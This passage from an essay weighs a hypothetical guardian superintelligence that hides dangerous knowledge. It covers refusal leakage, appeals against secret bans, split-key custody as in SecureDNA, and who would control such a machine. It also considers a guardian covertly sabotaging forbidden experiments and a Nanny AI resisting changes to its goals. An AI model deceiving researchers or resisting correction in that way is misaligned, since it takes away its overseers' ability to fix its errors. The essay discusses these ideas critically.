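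Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate anything it encountered and store the "recipe" for next time. That would work for many dangers, but a program may run harmlessly for years before it does damage, and a full simulation of a hostile superintelligence might be just as dangerous as the original. A better answer is for the guardian to examine only ideas that people are already close to using. It would then create fewer new dangers, though it would also have less time to prepare for the ones people found.

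Sandberg doubted that even a guardian superintelligence would be affordable, since it would have to process about as much information as the whole society it watched. Atkins thought the guardian would need to assess each new thing only once, so its cost might be more like that of electricity or government.

### What a refusal gives away

SecureDNA tells a customer when part of her order matches a hazard. Someone who sent many queries would learn much more, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. SecureDNA therefore limits how fast anyone can send queries.

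Such limits would protect an idea less well. If a guardian in 1938 had let physicists study every element except uranium, they would have learned where to look from a single refusal.

The guardian could refuse harmless projects as decoys. If it refused 99 of these for every dangerous one, each refused project would have only a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. But it would also stop 99 worthwhile projects, and a determined group could investigate all 100. The guardian could instead stay hidden and make forbidden experiments fail, but scientists would then be unable to tell whether a theory was false or forbidden, and the errors would spread into harmless research. The guardian would do less damage by letting people ask whatever they like and refusing the materials for an experiment, as SecureDNA does.

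### Appeals against a secret ban

People can't judge a ban if they don't know the reason for it. Mathematicians made this complaint about the NSA in the 1970s, but they could ignore the agency's requests and publish, whereas a guardian would enforce its decisions.

Outsiders can at least audit the software. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) examined SecureDNA's published code and design, without anyone having to reveal a secret hazard, and found a weakness that in some circumstances could let an attacker swap one of the database's replies for another. But auditors can't tell from the code whether a particular entry belongs in the database. If contributors could add entries that nobody else could read, a mistaken or malicious one might remain until a customer complained.

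An appeal panel could examine the reasons for a ban, but its members would then know the dangerous ideas. To limit this, each member could see only part of the evidence, or an AI built by a different team could hear the appeal and report only whether the ban should stand. The panel could also publish how often it overturns bans in each field. If it overturned 30 per cent of the bans in chemistry and 2 per cent in physics, chemists would have good grounds to demand changes, and nobody would have to disclose the secret research.

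Each ban could also lapse after a fixed period unless the panel renewed it. Each renewal would need new evidence, because American patent secrecy orders have sometimes stayed in force after the reasons for them were gone.

### Theft and divided custody

One theft could end the guardian's monopoly. SecureDNA reduces the risk of theft by splitting its key among several servers. In one arrangement that Baum and colleagues describe, any three of five servers can use the key together, but no server ever holds all of it. The servers replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief must break into three of them between replacements.

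Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into any given server in any two weeks. If one server held the whole key, the chance of losing it within a year would be about 23 per cent. With five servers and independent break-ins, it would be about one in 3,900. A flaw shared by all five servers could make the risk much higher, so different organizations should run them on different software.

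Divided custody works well for a list that a machine only compares with other things. But a guardian has to reason about what it knows, so at some point the knowledge must be in a usable form inside a computer. Encrypted computation might avoid this, but it is very slow.

Someone might also copy a model's knowledge by training another model on its answers. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve an earlier model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, since Anthropic blocks answers about advanced attacks. If so, knowledge that a model never reveals is hard to copy. A guardian that answered only yes or no would reveal little to someone training a model on its answers, but a thief who stole its files would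 get all of its knowledge.

### Who would control the guardian?

Whoever controlled the guardian would have the world's most dangerous knowledge and a machine able to stop anyone else from acquiring it. Goertzel considers whether its developers might secretly program it to obey only them. He first replies that they would be afraid to, because others who suspected it might capture and torture them. This is a poor deterrent, since honest developers would face the same suspicion. He also argues, more convincingly, that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely.

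Governments could also divide control of the guardian's instructions. For example, a change might need approval from five of seven governments chosen because they distrust one another. That would stop any one of them from seizing control, but not a coalition of five.

A narrow mandate would make the guardian less worth seizing. A dictator would gain much less from a machine that could only block a short, published list of acts than from one that answered questions and commanded robots. By that standard, Goertzel's Nanny has far too many powers. It would need few of them to prevent catastrophes, and most of its robots would work to end disease and poverty.

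### Mistakes that last

Today a badly governed country can learn from its neighbors, lose people to them or fall behind them. Bostrom points out that these corrections would not operate in a bad singleton, where "all the eggs are in one basket". He thinks surveillance and mind control might keep such a regime in power forever.

Goertzel imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the Nanny starts work, when it is too late to undo the mistake. He offers no remedy, writing only "Oops." The Nanny's reluctance to change its goals would keep them from drifting, but it would also preserve any error in them. Goertzel wants the Nanny to listen when people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, but admits that it might misunderstand this instruction too. Yudkowsky expects a benevolent superintelligence to notice that the arrangement is failing and step down, but that helps only if its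 makers succeeded in making it benevolent.

An expiry date would limit the damage if the guardian respected it. Goertzel calls his figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary. A term of ten or twenty years would be safer in one way, because people who remembered life without a guardian could help decide whether to renew it. They would also have to decide what to do with its secrets. If the guardian erased them, people might rediscover the dangers without protection, but if it passed them to a successor, the monopoly would continue.

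### Research around a closed question

Scientists can usually work around a missing detail, such as the sequence of one virus. Banning research on a question central to a field does far more harm, as Soviet geneticists found. Suppose a guardian refused all research on more efficient learning algorithms without giving a reason. Neuroscientists and statisticians would keep running into the ban in their own work, unable to tell whether they were near a real danger or the guardian had made a mistake. Cautious supervisors would steer students away from the whole area, but bolder people would study the refusals for clues to what the guardian was hiding.

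People would also become worse at checking the guardian. If it failed, perhaps nobody would understand the danger it had been containing. Sandberg preferred a messier world in which disasters sometimes happen but many people are free to develop countermeasures. Atkins called this gambling, a reasonable objection for a danger that could kill everyone at once, because nobody would be left to develop countermeasures.

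The guardian could reduce the harm by explaining as much as it safely could. It might name the general kind of danger, or supply a useful result without the method behind it. A guardian that could block every dangerous act, such as the Sysop, would have little need to hide knowledge, because people could study a weapon that nobody was able to use. A weaker guardian would need secrecy much more, but it could not stop people from rediscovering what it hid.

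### Is a machine a lesser intrusion than a person?

People dislike surveillance partly because a human watcher may gossip, sneer or use what he learns against them. A machine need not do any of these things. Yudkowsky's *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001) argues that people fear every mind that might watch them because they have known only human minds. He thought that if a superintelligence had no wish to interfere in your private life, its indifference could protect you as reliably as a law of physics.

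He is probably right about embarrassment. Software already reads people's emails to find spam, and few people feel spied on. But unlike a spam filter, a guardian might block an experiment because of something in a scientist's notes. That gives her a reason to leave it out, even if no person will ever read them.

Some people object more to the guardian's power than to its monitoring. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, the programmer Gordon Worley (2001) was most bothered that a guardian called the Sysop could refuse to let him use his own computers as he wished, even if he had built them. Worley was defending property, but the philosopher Philip Pettit has made a similar point about freedom in general. He argues that people who live at the mercy of a kind master are not free, even if the master never interferes. A defender of the guardian could reply that everyone already lives at the mercy of governments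 with nuclear weapons, and that an impartial machine might be an improvement. That depends on the machine's motives, which nobody yet has a reliable way to verify.

Replacing the human reader would not remove the legal limit on mind reading either, even if the guardian told no one what it found.
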